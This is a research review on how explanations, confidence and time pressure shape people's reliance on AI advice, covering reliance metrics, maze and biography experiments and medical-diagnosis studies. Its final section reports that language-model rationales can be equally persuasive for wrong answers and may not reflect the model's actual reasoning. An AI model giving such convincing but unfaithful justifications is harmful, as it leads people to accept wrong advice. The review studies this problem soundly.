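# How explanations, self-confidence and time pressure affect decisions people make with AI

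## What a joint decision is and how reliance on AI is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. Doctors work this way with software that reads scans, and lenders and recruiters with software that scores applicants. The decision is left to a person partly because someone has to bear responsibility for the outcome, and partly in the hope that the person will catch the software's mistakes. Besides the quality of the software, the final decision can depend on the explanation on the screen, how sure people are of their own answer, how sure the system appears to be, information that only the person or only the system has, the time available, and the consequences of a mistake. Two comparisons matter throughout: whether the person decides better with the AI than without it, and whether the pair decides better than the AI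 would alone.

### One X-ray, two procedures

For example, in *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) built an interface for veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. The left of the screen shows an X-ray of a dog. Next to it is a list of 33 possible findings, each with the software's estimate, as a percentage, of how likely it is to be present. A red triangle marks every finding at 60% or above. For each finding, the radiologist sets a slider to a likelihood, chooses "present" or "absent", and notes whether a colleague should give a second opinion. The percentages and triangles are the AI advice, and the radiologist's choice is the final decision.

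Every measure of good or bad reliance also needs a standard for the right answer, and "right" means only agreement with that standard. Fogliato and colleagues used images that 10 to 13 radiologists had already labelled independently, and they counted a finding as present when at least half of them had seen it.

In an advice-first procedure, the radiologist sees the percentages and triangles from the start. In an answer-first procedure, the radiologist examines the image without them, records a provisional diagnosis, clicks a button to reveal the advice, and may then revise the diagnosis. Fogliato and colleagues call these the one-step and two-step workflows; other researchers call them "concurrent" and "sequential". Long before AI, psychologists also used the answer-first procedure to study human advisers, under the name "judge-advisor system". In some variants, the software makes the person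 wait for the advice or gives it only on request.

Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's answer matters because of anchoring, the tendency for the first answer a person considers to influence their final judgment. A radiologist who opens an image and reads "85%" next to a finding starts from the software's opinion, while one who has already written "absent" starts from their own, and reconsidering a finished judgment takes effort. People who answer first are therefore still anchored, but to their own answer instead of the AI's.

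Answer-first is very useful to researchers because it records what the person thought before the advice arrived. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, whose measures need a first answer, concede that asking for one alters the task and may make people cling to what they said. Many workplaces never ask for a first answer, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. One workaround that Schemmer and colleagues suggest is to model how people answer without help and use the model's prediction in place of the missing first answer, though this is also an approximation.

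### Reliance is behaviour, trust is an attitude

Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the AI's advice. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice when one's own answer is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) describe success as accepting the AI's correct predictions and correcting its incorrect ones. If this happens often enough, the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone, which is called complementary performance.

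Trust is an attitude, and people can act against it, so measuring trust is not a substitute for measuring reliance. Trust is easier to measure, and researchers often do so by asking people to rate statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank client, who may distrust an adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general and turn down one particular recommendation. Time limits, perceived risk and self-confidence can all affect whether people act in line with their attitude, which is why Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) makes the milder claim that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it.

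Even if trust ratings predicted reliance perfectly, they would still describe the system as a whole, whereas good reliance means judging each case, such as taking the advice on one X-ray and refusing it on the next. Raees and Papangelis note that people may also trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them, and such a rating doesn't show whether they could spot its errors. It is better to measure behaviour, though it takes some care to specify which behaviour.

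### When the answer is a number

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains why the distance between a person's final answer and the AI's advice is a misleading measure of reliance. Suppose the decision is an estimate on a scale from 0 to 100, the advice is 60 and the final answer is 58. The person may have moved up from 40 because of the advice, or may have chosen 58 before seeing the advice and then ignored it.

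The usual remedy is the weight of advice, which relates the person's movement to the distance between the first answer and the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a person first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and then answers 50, the weight they gave the advice is (50 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.5, meaning they moved halfway towards it. A weight of 0 means they did not move, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the advice outright. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) use a version of this measure for pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue. They suggest, as a rough norm, that a weight of about 0.5 is generally sensible when advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate.

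The same formula can be rearranged to give the final answer as a weighted average: (1 − w) times the initial estimate plus w times the advice, where w is the weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) interprets w/(1 − w) as the precision that the person ascribes to the advice relative to their own estimate. At a weight of 0.5 the ratio is 1, so the two count as equally precise, and at 0.75 the advice counts as three times as precise.

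If the final answer is 70, the weight of advice is (70 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 1.5. The weight can no longer be interpreted in terms of precision, because 1.5/(1 − 1.5) = −3 and precision cannot be negative. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) calls going past the advice "overshooting" and moving away from it, which gives a weight below zero, "contradicting".

Overshooting the AI's estimate can be correct. Suppose a person thinks an event is 60% likely and the AI, using separate evidence, estimates 70%. If the event and its opposite were equally likely before anyone saw the evidence, multiplying the two odds gives 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, or a probability of about 78%. Someone who reasons correctly therefore ends above both estimates, with a weight of advice of 1.8.

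Many researchers cut such values off at 1, but *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) cuts them off at 5 to include people whose confidence rises above the level given in the advice. The answer of 70 therefore counts as 1 under the first cutoff and 1.5 under the second, so averages from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable.

A normalised form avoids the cut-off. With F for the final answer, I for the initial one and A for the advice, it is

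|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

where the bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. The result always lies between 0 and 1. For a final answer of 50 it is 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5, the same as before. For 70 it is 30/(10 + 30) = 0.75. The table adds a few more final answers, all from a start of 40 and advice of 60.

| Final answer | Weight of advice | Normalised form |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
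| 45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 55 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.6 |

The two measures agree when the final estimate lies between the initial estimate and the advice. Outside that range, the normalised form loses the direction of the change. A score of 0.75 could mean that the person stopped short of the advice at 55 or overshot it to 70, and 0.25 could mean a small step towards the advice or a larger one away from it. An overshoot to 100 also scores lower than one to 70.

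The plain weight of advice, if unclipped, shows whether a person moved toward or away from the advice and whether they went past it. But it can be extreme or undefined when the initial estimate is close or equal to the advice. With an initial estimate of 59, advice of 60 and a final answer of 62, the weight is 3. With an initial estimate of 60, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* drops cases in which the person's and the AI's predictions differ by less than 0.15 on its scale. That is reasonable, but it removes the cases where the two already agreed. When the advice and initial estimate are identical, the normalised form gives 0.5 for any move and is undefined (zero divided by zero) if the person doesn't move.

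An average weight also doesn't show how a person used the advice in each case. A mean of 0.5 over ten cases could come from someone who moves halfway toward the advice every time, or from someone who adopts it fully five times and ignores it five times.

The larger gap is that neither formula includes the correct value. The move from 40 to 50 has a weight of 0.5 whether the correct value is 50, so that the person ended up exactly right, or 40, so that they gave up a right answer. Weight of advice measures how much the advice influenced someone, and whether it improved their answer has to be calculated separately.

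### When the answer is yes or no

With two possible answers the truth is easier to bring in. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the cases where the person's first answer already matches the advice, because there nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. What remains is disagreement, and in a yes/no question exactly one side of a disagreement is right. If the AI is right, its advice is helpful; if the person is right, the advice is harmful. That gives two rates:

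- the share of helpful advice accepted: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the fraction in which the person switched (Schemmer and colleagues call it relative AI reliance, or RAIR);
- the share of harmful advice resisted: of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the fraction in which the person held firm (relative self-reliance, or RSR).

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. A person who accepts all of the AI's advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while a person who ignores it scores the reverse.

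An invented example shows how the rates determine accuracy. A person and an AI judge the same 100 cases. Both are right in 58, only the person in 12, only the AI in 22, and neither in 8. The person then sees the AI's advice, keeps every answer it agrees with, accepts 15 of the 22 helpful recommendations and rejects 6 of the 12 harmful ones.

| Right before the advice | Cases | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
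| Both | 58 | 58 |
| Only the AI | 22 | 15 |
| Only the person | 12 | 6 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79 |

The person alone would have scored 58 + 12 = 70, so the advice added nine correct answers, bringing the pair to 79. The AI alone would have scored 58 + 22 = 80, one more than the pair. If the person had known whom to believe in every disagreement, the pair would have scored 58 + 22 + 12 = 92. That is the highest possible score for someone who never abandons an answer that the AI confirms, because the person and the AI were both wrong in the other eight cases.

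According to an inequality in Schemmer and colleagues' paper, a person advised by an AI outperforms the AI alone if they resist more harmful recommendations than they refuse helpful ones. In this example, the person resists 6 harmful recommendations and refuses 7 helpful ones, so they get one fewer case right than the AI. To outperform it, they would have to accept two more helpful recommendations, resist two more harmful ones, or do one of each.

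This person had some ability to tell good advice from bad, accepting 68% of the helpful recommendations and 50% of the harmful ones. Someone who switched to the AI's answer just as often, but at random, would get about 76 cases right on average, roughly three fewer than this person did. That ability was still not enough to justify overruling this AI, because following it every time would have been more accurate.

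*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes two cruder measures that many studies report. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, which is 87% in the example. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer, here 21 of 34, or 62%. Neither measure shows whether switching helped or harmed. Two other people could each switch in 21 of the same 34 disagreements and have identical agreement and switch fractions, but very different scores. One accepts 21 helpful recommendations and no harmful ones, and scores 91. The other accepts all 12 harmful recommendations and only 9 helpful ones, and scores 67, which is worse than working alone.

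Schoeffer and colleagues make the same point for advice-first procedures, where the person gives no initial answer to compare with the final one. If an AI is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person follows it in 7 of 10, the final accuracy can range from 40% to 100%, depending on which three recommendations the person rejects. They also derive the minimum number of recommendations a person must follow to beat the AI. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, a person who follows fewer than 60 of its recommendations can't beat it, because at most 20 of the 41 or more they reject can be wrong, so they reject more right recommendations than wrong ones.

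Researchers calculate "overreliance" in different ways. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) counts wrong final decisions among all cases where the AI is wrong, which in the example is 6 + 8 of 20, or 70%. Schemmer and colleagues would count only cases of harmful advice, which gives 6 of 12, or 50%. The gap is wider for underreliance, where 7 wrong decisions are 9% of the 80 cases where the AI is right but 32% of the 22 cases of helpful advice. Both methods are valid. Counting all the AI's errors shows how many end up in the final decision, whatever the reason, while counting only disagreements isolates the errors that the advice caused. There is an ethical difference between a doctor who gave up a correct diagnosis because of the software and one who would have missed it anyway, and they can be told apart only if the doctor's first answer was recorded.

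Definitions of complementary performance also vary. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the person working with the AI outperform the AI alone. When the AI is the stronger of the two, as in the example, a pair that meets this definition also outperforms the person alone. But when the person is stronger, the pair can meet it and still do worse than the person would alone, as when the AI scores 70, the person scores 80 and the pair scores 75.

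Whether a ceiling like 92 can be reached depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person could learn to notice, from random ones, which don't. If all the errors were random, nobody could recognise them, so complementary performance would be impossible and the best policy would be to always follow whichever party is more accurate on average.

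### Calibration

Confidence may help people recognise them. Many systems attach a probability to their answer, called model confidence, and people have a sense of how likely they are to be right themselves, called self-confidence. Either is useful only to the extent that it matches how often the answers are right, which is called calibration. If a system gives 100 answers with a stated confidence of 80% and 80 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident, and if 95 are right, it is underconfident. The same test works for a person.

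The confidence percentage on a screen may never have been checked against real frequencies. Fogliato and colleagues told their radiologists, in lay terms, that a finding the software marked 60% might not be present in 60 of 100 such images.

A system's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help a person find its errors. If a system reports 80% confidence in each of 100 answers and 80 are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which 20 are wrong. Another system might report 90% confidence in 50 answers and get 45 right, and 70% confidence in the other 50 and get 35 right. Its overall accuracy and calibration are just as good, but 15 of its 20 errors are among the answers it marked as less certain, so a person with limited time can check those first.

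When a person and an AI disagree, the more confident one is not always more likely to be right. Suppose a person feels 90% sure but is right only 60% of the time when they feel that way, while the AI states 75% confidence and is right 75% of the time when it does. The person should switch to the AI's answer, even though they would be tempted to keep their own if they compared only the confidence levels.

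## When people check an explanation

An AI's stated confidence can help people decide which answers to check, but it doesn't give them any reasoning to examine. Designers therefore add explanations, such as highlighted words in a text, a list of the features that most influenced the answer, a rule that covers the case, or the steps that lead to the answer. Language models also write rationales in prose, which can persuade as well as inform.

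An explanation can prevent a mistake only if the person notices it, decides that checking it is worth the effort, compares it with the case, and then keeps or changes their answer accordingly. Most of the disagreement between experiments comes from the middle two of these steps.

### The early null results

In early experiments, explanations rarely improved decisions. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of texts and answer logic questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The similar accuracy matters because following a much better AI more often would raise people's accuracy even if they understood nothing. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the explanations made people rely more on the AI's advice, whether it was correct or not. People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but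 Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability* that they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

Buçinca and colleagues (2020) found something similar when people judged the fat content of food. AI predictions made them more accurate, with or without explanations. They also warned against proxy tasks, in which people predict what the AI will answer instead of making the decision themselves. An explanation can help people predict the AI's answer without helping them make the decision.

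To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare it with the AI's prediction alone, not just with no AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) makes this comparison within a single decision by showing people the prediction and the explanation in separate stages. It concludes that the value of AI support depends on the task.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the early tasks were flawed because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. To check a meal's calorie estimate using a list of ingredients, for example, a person has to guess the calories in each ingredient and add them up, which is hardly easier than guessing the calories in the meal.

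### Is checking worth the effort?

In their cost-benefit account, overreliance is a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. A person can rely on the AI, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or verifying the AI's answer. Each strategy has costs, such as time and mental effort, and benefits, such as pay or the satisfaction of being right. People choose the strategy with the highest subjective utility, which is the benefits they perceive minus the costs they perceive.

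*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) expresses part of this idea in a formula. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth nothing. A person who solves the task alone is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and solving takes effort worth λ. Solving is then worthwhile only if

p − λ > q

If a correct answer is worth 1 point and the effort of solving the problem subtracts 0.1, a person who would be right 85% of the time averages 0.75 by solving it. Accepting the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time averages 0.80. The person does better by accepting, even if they know they are more accurate than the AI.

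An explanation can help a person catch the AI's errors if checking the answer with it takes much less effort than solving the task. The account therefore predicts that explanations will reduce overreliance most when the task takes a lot of work and the explanation is easy to check. It also predicts that people will rely less on wrong advice when more is at stake.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions with mazes. Participants had to say which of four possible exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. In some conditions, a highlighted line showed the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Participants practised with feedback, then worked without it, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

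Five experiments with 731 people in total varied the costs and benefits:

| What varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, and whether the AI's path was visible | 340 | The path reduced overreliance on large mazes, with no clear effect on small or medium ones |
| Path drawn on the maze or written out as directions | 340, half of them from the first experiment | Less overreliance with the drawn path, on medium and large mazes |
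| How obvious the AI's mistake was | 286, all but 31 from the first two experiments | Less overreliance the more obvious the mistake |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| How much pay people would give up to get the explanation | 76 | More for medium mazes than small ones, and more for drawn paths than written ones |

The small mazes were 10 by 10 squares and the large ones 50 by 50. On the large mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong answer appear to have been almost six times as high without the path (estimated effect 1.74, apparently in log-odds, with a 95% credible interval of 0.89 to 2.76). On medium mazes, the estimate was 0.92, but the interval included zero.

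The written explanations gave the same path as the drawing, but as directions ("left, left, up, right") that people had to trace themselves. In an exploratory analysis, people overrelied on the AI as much with these directions as with no explanation. A complete and accurate explanation can still fail to reduce overreliance if it's too tedious to check.

In the version that made mistakes easiest to see, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each, but the result suggests that people rarely follow advice they can see is wrong.

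The bonus experiment shows that checking can earn people very little. If the AI is right 80% of the time, even a perfect check raises the chance of a right answer by only 20 percentage points. On average, that adds a fifth of a cent when the bonus is 1 cent and 10 cents when it is 50 cents. The larger bonus reduced overreliance (an estimate of 0.93), but the drawn path had a larger effect in the same experiment (2.47).

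In the last experiment, participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving one with the explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find the amount at which participants liked both options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for the drawn path on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for a written one. As the account predicts, they valued explanations most in roughly the conditions where explanations save the most work.

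The mazes suited the theory unusually well, however. Their explanations were perfect by design, so anyone who followed the line would find the AI's error. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier tested the idea on questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. The effect did not look large, so they stopped both studies well short of the planned number of participants and did not report the values. They think that even the "hard" version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was too easy, since many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text. That is plausible, but the evidence still comes from a second task, chosen after they had stopped the studies on the first. The maze experiments show that making an explanation easy to check can reduce overreliance, but they provide little evidence of how many real tasks allow this.

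### Can the explanation settle the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and they think few explanations do. The maze is a good case because a path is hard to find but quick to check. The same is true of NP-complete problems, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is fast.

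The style of an explanation matters less than whether it lets the reader verify the answer. Suppose someone asks an AI where Albert Einstein was born, and it answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can check the answer at a glance. Now suppose the AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights praise for the special effects. The reviewer may still call the film terrible in a sentence that isn't highlighted, so the reader has to read the whole review to check the AI's judgment, which is the original task.

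Some explanations can prove only one of the possible answers. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has none. If there are three exits, a path to one of them proves very little about which is nearest. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest paths to all three would make the person and the AI better together than either alone, because the person could compare the paths.

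Their argument also shows how much a reliable check is worth. Suppose the AI is right with probability q, and the person can always tell whether it is. They accept its right answers and solve the remaining cases themselves, with a probability p of being right. If p stays the same on the cases the AI gets wrong, the pair's accuracy is

q + (1 − q)p

If a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time, the pair reaches 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96%. In Fok and Weld's example, even an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%.

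Lists of important features seldom allow such a check. They can reveal a glaring mistake, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But an AI can be wrong for a reason that sounds sensible. A person may also reject a correct answer after noticing that the AI reached it for a bad reason. Even when an explanation exposes an error, the person still has to find the right answer alone. For some questions, such as whether someone will commit another crime, nobody can verify the answer at the time of the decision.

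On this view, an explanation for a single decision doesn't have to be faithful to how the AI reached its answer. A valid path through the maze proves the exit is right even if the AI found it some other way. Faithful explanations may still help people learn over time what the AI is good at, or help engineers find faults in it.

Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in five, and in all five the person and AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. The studies also used different tasks, so some of the difference could come from the tasks rather than the explanations.

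### Hard to solve and hard to judge

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in Munich that seems at first to contradict the maze results. The 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether the person described was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's prediction above the text. About half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the prediction.

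The researchers wanted to know what happens when the AI is wrong, so they picked 14 biographies that it had misclassified and on which most people in a preliminary test disagreed with it. Each participant judged some of these without help and five of them with the AI, mixed in with 14 biographies that the AI had classified correctly. The unaided answers provided a difficulty score. With a for the share of people who chose the most popular answer, it is

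difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

where 0.2 is the lowest possible share with five options. The easiest biography scored 0.1, meaning that 92% of people agreed on an answer, and the hardest scored 0.66, meaning that only 47% did. The score measures how much people disagree, so a biography on which nearly everyone chose the same wrong profession would count as easy.

On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong AI predictions than people who did not. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones, people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong predictions. At every level of difficulty, both groups gave the AI's wrong answer more often than unaided people did.

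The evidence for this pattern is modest. The effect of highlights on agreement with the AI varied significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039, against the usual threshold of 0.05), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.118). Zhang and colleagues also divided the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups and measured how much the AI's wrong prediction swayed people compared with no AI. Highlights made no significant difference in any group.

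The two experiments differ in what "hard" means:

| | Mazes | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a case hard | The search takes longer, but one exit is clearly right | Several professions seem to fit |
| What the explanation shows | A path that the person can test | Words that influenced the AI |
| Effect on overreliance in easy cases | None detected | Lower |
| Effect on overreliance in hard cases | Lower | None, or slightly higher |

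The cost-benefit account fits the hard cases if it also considers whether people have something to check the explanation against. On a large maze, people can quickly inspect the path instead of doing a long search. On an unclear biography, the highlighted word "patients" could point to a physician, a surgeon or a psychologist, and people can't tell which is right by studying the highlight longer. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that people who don't know the answer have nothing to check the AI against.

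The cost-benefit account fits the easy cases less well. It predicts little benefit from explanations when people could easily do the task alone, and Zhang and colleagues had expected none. The results may differ because people seldom overrelied on the AI in small mazes, which left little to improve, whereas wrong predictions misled people even on easy biographies. Highlights may have reminded them to look at the text. These are guesses made after the fact, and the account doesn't by itself predict when people will skip a check that takes almost no effort.

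If checking an answer requires knowledge of the subject, experts should overrely on AI less. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors still made the wrong decision 66% of the time, compared with 76% for online participants. Tutors also overrelied less than online participants when both groups saw highlights, but the highlights themselves had no notable effect. The tutors' small advantage seems to have come from what they already knew.

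### When an explanation raises trust

An explanation can also change how people see the AI, whether or not they check the explanation. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers counted how often people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and how often they switched from a right one to a wrong one.

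Participants then rated how transparent the AI seemed, how competent they thought it was, and how far they held it responsible for the outcome. A statistical model estimated how these ratings were connected to each other and to the switches. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent (a coefficient of 0.192). Transparency was connected to harmful switches in three ways:

- directly, it went with fewer harmful switches (−0.255);
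- it went with more trust in the AI's competence, which went with more harmful switches (0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211);
- it went with giving the AI more responsibility, which also went with more harmful switches (0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217).

The two indirect effects add up to 0.428, more than offsetting the direct effect, so the total effect is 0.173. In this model, people who thought they understood the AI were somewhat more careful, but they also trusted it more and felt less responsible, and on balance they gave up more right answers. Transparency was also associated with more helpful switches overall (0.174), although none of the individual paths to them was significant.

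Only the explanations were randomly assigned, so the rest of the model shows correlations. People may have called the AI transparent because they already trusted it, or to justify a switch they had already made. The direct protective effect is also fragile, since it was barely significant (p = 0.045) and appears only when the model holds trust and responsibility constant. In the raw data, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches. Most importantly, the correlation between seeing an explanation and making harmful switches was just 0.105, too weak to be statistically significant with 200 people. The study therefore doesn't show that these explanations backfired, though its account of how explanations could backfire is plausible.

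The AI's advice was also unusually inaccurate. The original model was 98% accurate, but Matschak and colleagues altered its inputs so that participants saw correct advice only half the time. On average, participants gave up one right answer and corrected 0.6 wrong ones over the 12 cars. With a more accurate AI, the same increase in trust would produce more helpful switches and fewer harmful ones.

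### Who checks

Vasconcelos and colleagues found no effect of need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, on how much explanations helped with large mazes. Psychologists measure this trait with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." If effort is what stops people from checking, people with a high need for cognition should check more.

In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) studied the trait in more realistic decisions. They had 288 people accept or reject eight loan applications. Some decided without AI, some saw an AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy, and others also saw one of four kinds of explanation: similar past applications, the contribution of each feature, a rule, or counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the AI to decide differently. The AI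 was right on five of the eight applications, although participants read that it was 83% accurate.

Neither explanations based on features (p = 0.035) nor counterfactuals (p = 0.015) improved accuracy by the study's strict threshold of 0.01. Counterfactuals came closer, though participants found them harder to understand than feature contributions. People with high and low need for cognition did not differ in accuracy or in how demanding they found the task. Both groups ranked the explanation as more important to their decision than the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy, but less important than the applicant's details. This suggests that they noticed the explanations but had difficulty getting anything useful out of them.

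A second paper, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), reports a different result using partly the same data. It combined loan decisions with decisions about job applicants, with 242 participants in total. It compared local explanations, which show what mattered in one case, with model-centric ones, which summarise how the AI decides in general.

When the AI was right, people decided correctly more often with local explanations. The regression implies an increase from about 49% to 59% correct when the AI's confidence was low, and from 73% to 81% when it was high. But in these cases a correct decision was one that agreed with the AI, so the increase could reflect either better judgment or greater willingness to follow the AI.

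When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, local explanations appeared to help people with low need for cognition and harm those with high need for cognition. Cau and Spano report that people low in this trait copied the AI's mistake 11% of the time with local explanations and 28% with model-centric ones. For people high in the trait, the rates were 24% and 17%. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking may reason their way into accepting a wrong answer. That is possible, but the result rests on 133 decisions and is only just significant (p = 0.041). The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the paper's regression table, which implies rates between 62% and 81% for the hiring task. The larger loan experiment showed no effect of the trait, so there is little reason yet to tailor explanations to it.

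### What better explanations could achieve

Even if people weighed every explanation correctly, better explanations would not reduce every kind of error. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt show this in *Beyond the Black Box* with a mathematical model of a rational person for whom thinking takes effort. In the model, the AI's prediction is sometimes reliable and sometimes no better than a coin toss, and the explanation is a clue to which it is. The person combines the prediction and the clue, then decides how much effort to put into examining the case. "Explainability" is the accuracy of this clue.

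The main result applies when the AI's prediction alone does not convince the person to stop thinking. Better explanations do not change accuracy, overreliance or underreliance until their quality reaches a threshold. Beyond that threshold, accuracy rises and overreliance falls, but underreliance increases.

The threshold exists because a weak clue never makes the person sure enough to skip their own examination. Once the clue is strong enough, they accept some well-explained predictions without examining the case, and these are mostly right. But a more accurate clue also gives them more reason to distrust poorly explained predictions, so they reject more of these, including some that are correct. Fewer wrongful rejections among the best-explained predictions can't offset this, because the person already accepts all of those, so the total number of wrongful rejections rises.

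People still make mistakes even when the clue is perfect, because after learning that a prediction is worthless, they have to work out the answer alone, and at some point more thinking isn't worth the effort. The model also implies that explanations improve accuracy more when thinking takes more effort, which matches the results from the large mazes. A study that measures only overreliance could overstate the benefit of an explanation, because it wouldn't count the times people reject correct advice.

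The model assumes that people know how informative an explanation is. In the car-price experiment, participants could not learn this because nobody told them which of their answers were right.

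## Written explanations from language models and their persuasive effect

Boyacı and colleagues assume in their model that an explanation gives people evidence about whether the AI's prediction is reliable, and that people know how good that evidence is. Both assumptions are doubtful when a language model writes the explanation, because it can give equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers.

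Models such as GPT-4 write both an answer and the reasons for it by repeatedly adding a likely next word or word fragment. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, therefore regard the reasons as a plausible story that accompanies the answer and may not reflect how the model reached it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between the plausibility, faithfulness and utility of an explanation. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent, faithful if it matches the model's actual computation, and useful if it helps people do something, such as decide correctly. Polished writing makes an explanation more plausible, but the explanation can still be unfaithful or useless.

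### How much a good argument proves

Suppose an AI is right with probability q. It writes a convincing rationale for a share r of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, once someone has read a convincing rationale, the odds that the AI is right are

q / (1 − q) × r / w

If an AI is right 75% of the time, the odds that a given answer is right start at 3 to 1. If it writes convincing explanations for 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones, seeing a convincing explanation raises the odds only to 3 × 0.90/0.85, or about 3.2 to 1, which is a probability of 76%. If it wrote them for only 30% of its wrong answers, the odds would rise to 9 to 1, or 90%, and the reader could reasonably be less wary. The change in the odds depends only on the ratio between these two rates, so a model that explains every answer convincingly gives the reader no information about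 which answers are right.

Explanations from other people seem to favor correct answers more than explanations from AI do. *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, cites an experiment by Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024) on financial advice between peers. Explanations in that experiment helped true answers spread more than false ones, largely because people who were right gave richer explanations. Khanna and colleagues argue that AI explanations lack this difference, at least in medicine, where the text supporting a wrong diagnosis is about as rich as the text supporting a right one.

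Researchers tested how GPT-4's advice affected the diagnoses of 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 real cases and assigned probabilities to the possible diagnoses, then saw GPT-4's advice and revised the probabilities. The researchers paid the students according to how accurate their probabilities were. The advice gave either one diagnosis or a set of probabilities, with or without an explanation. GPT-4 was right 73.4% of the time.

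Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when GPT-4 was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues calculated from the size of the revisions that the students must have believed the explained advice to be about 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. The students therefore gave wrong advice somewhat less weight, but still more than GPT-4's record justified. Students unsure of their own diagnosis lost 14.4 points from wrong advice with an explanation and gained 13.8 from right advice, while confident students barely changed.

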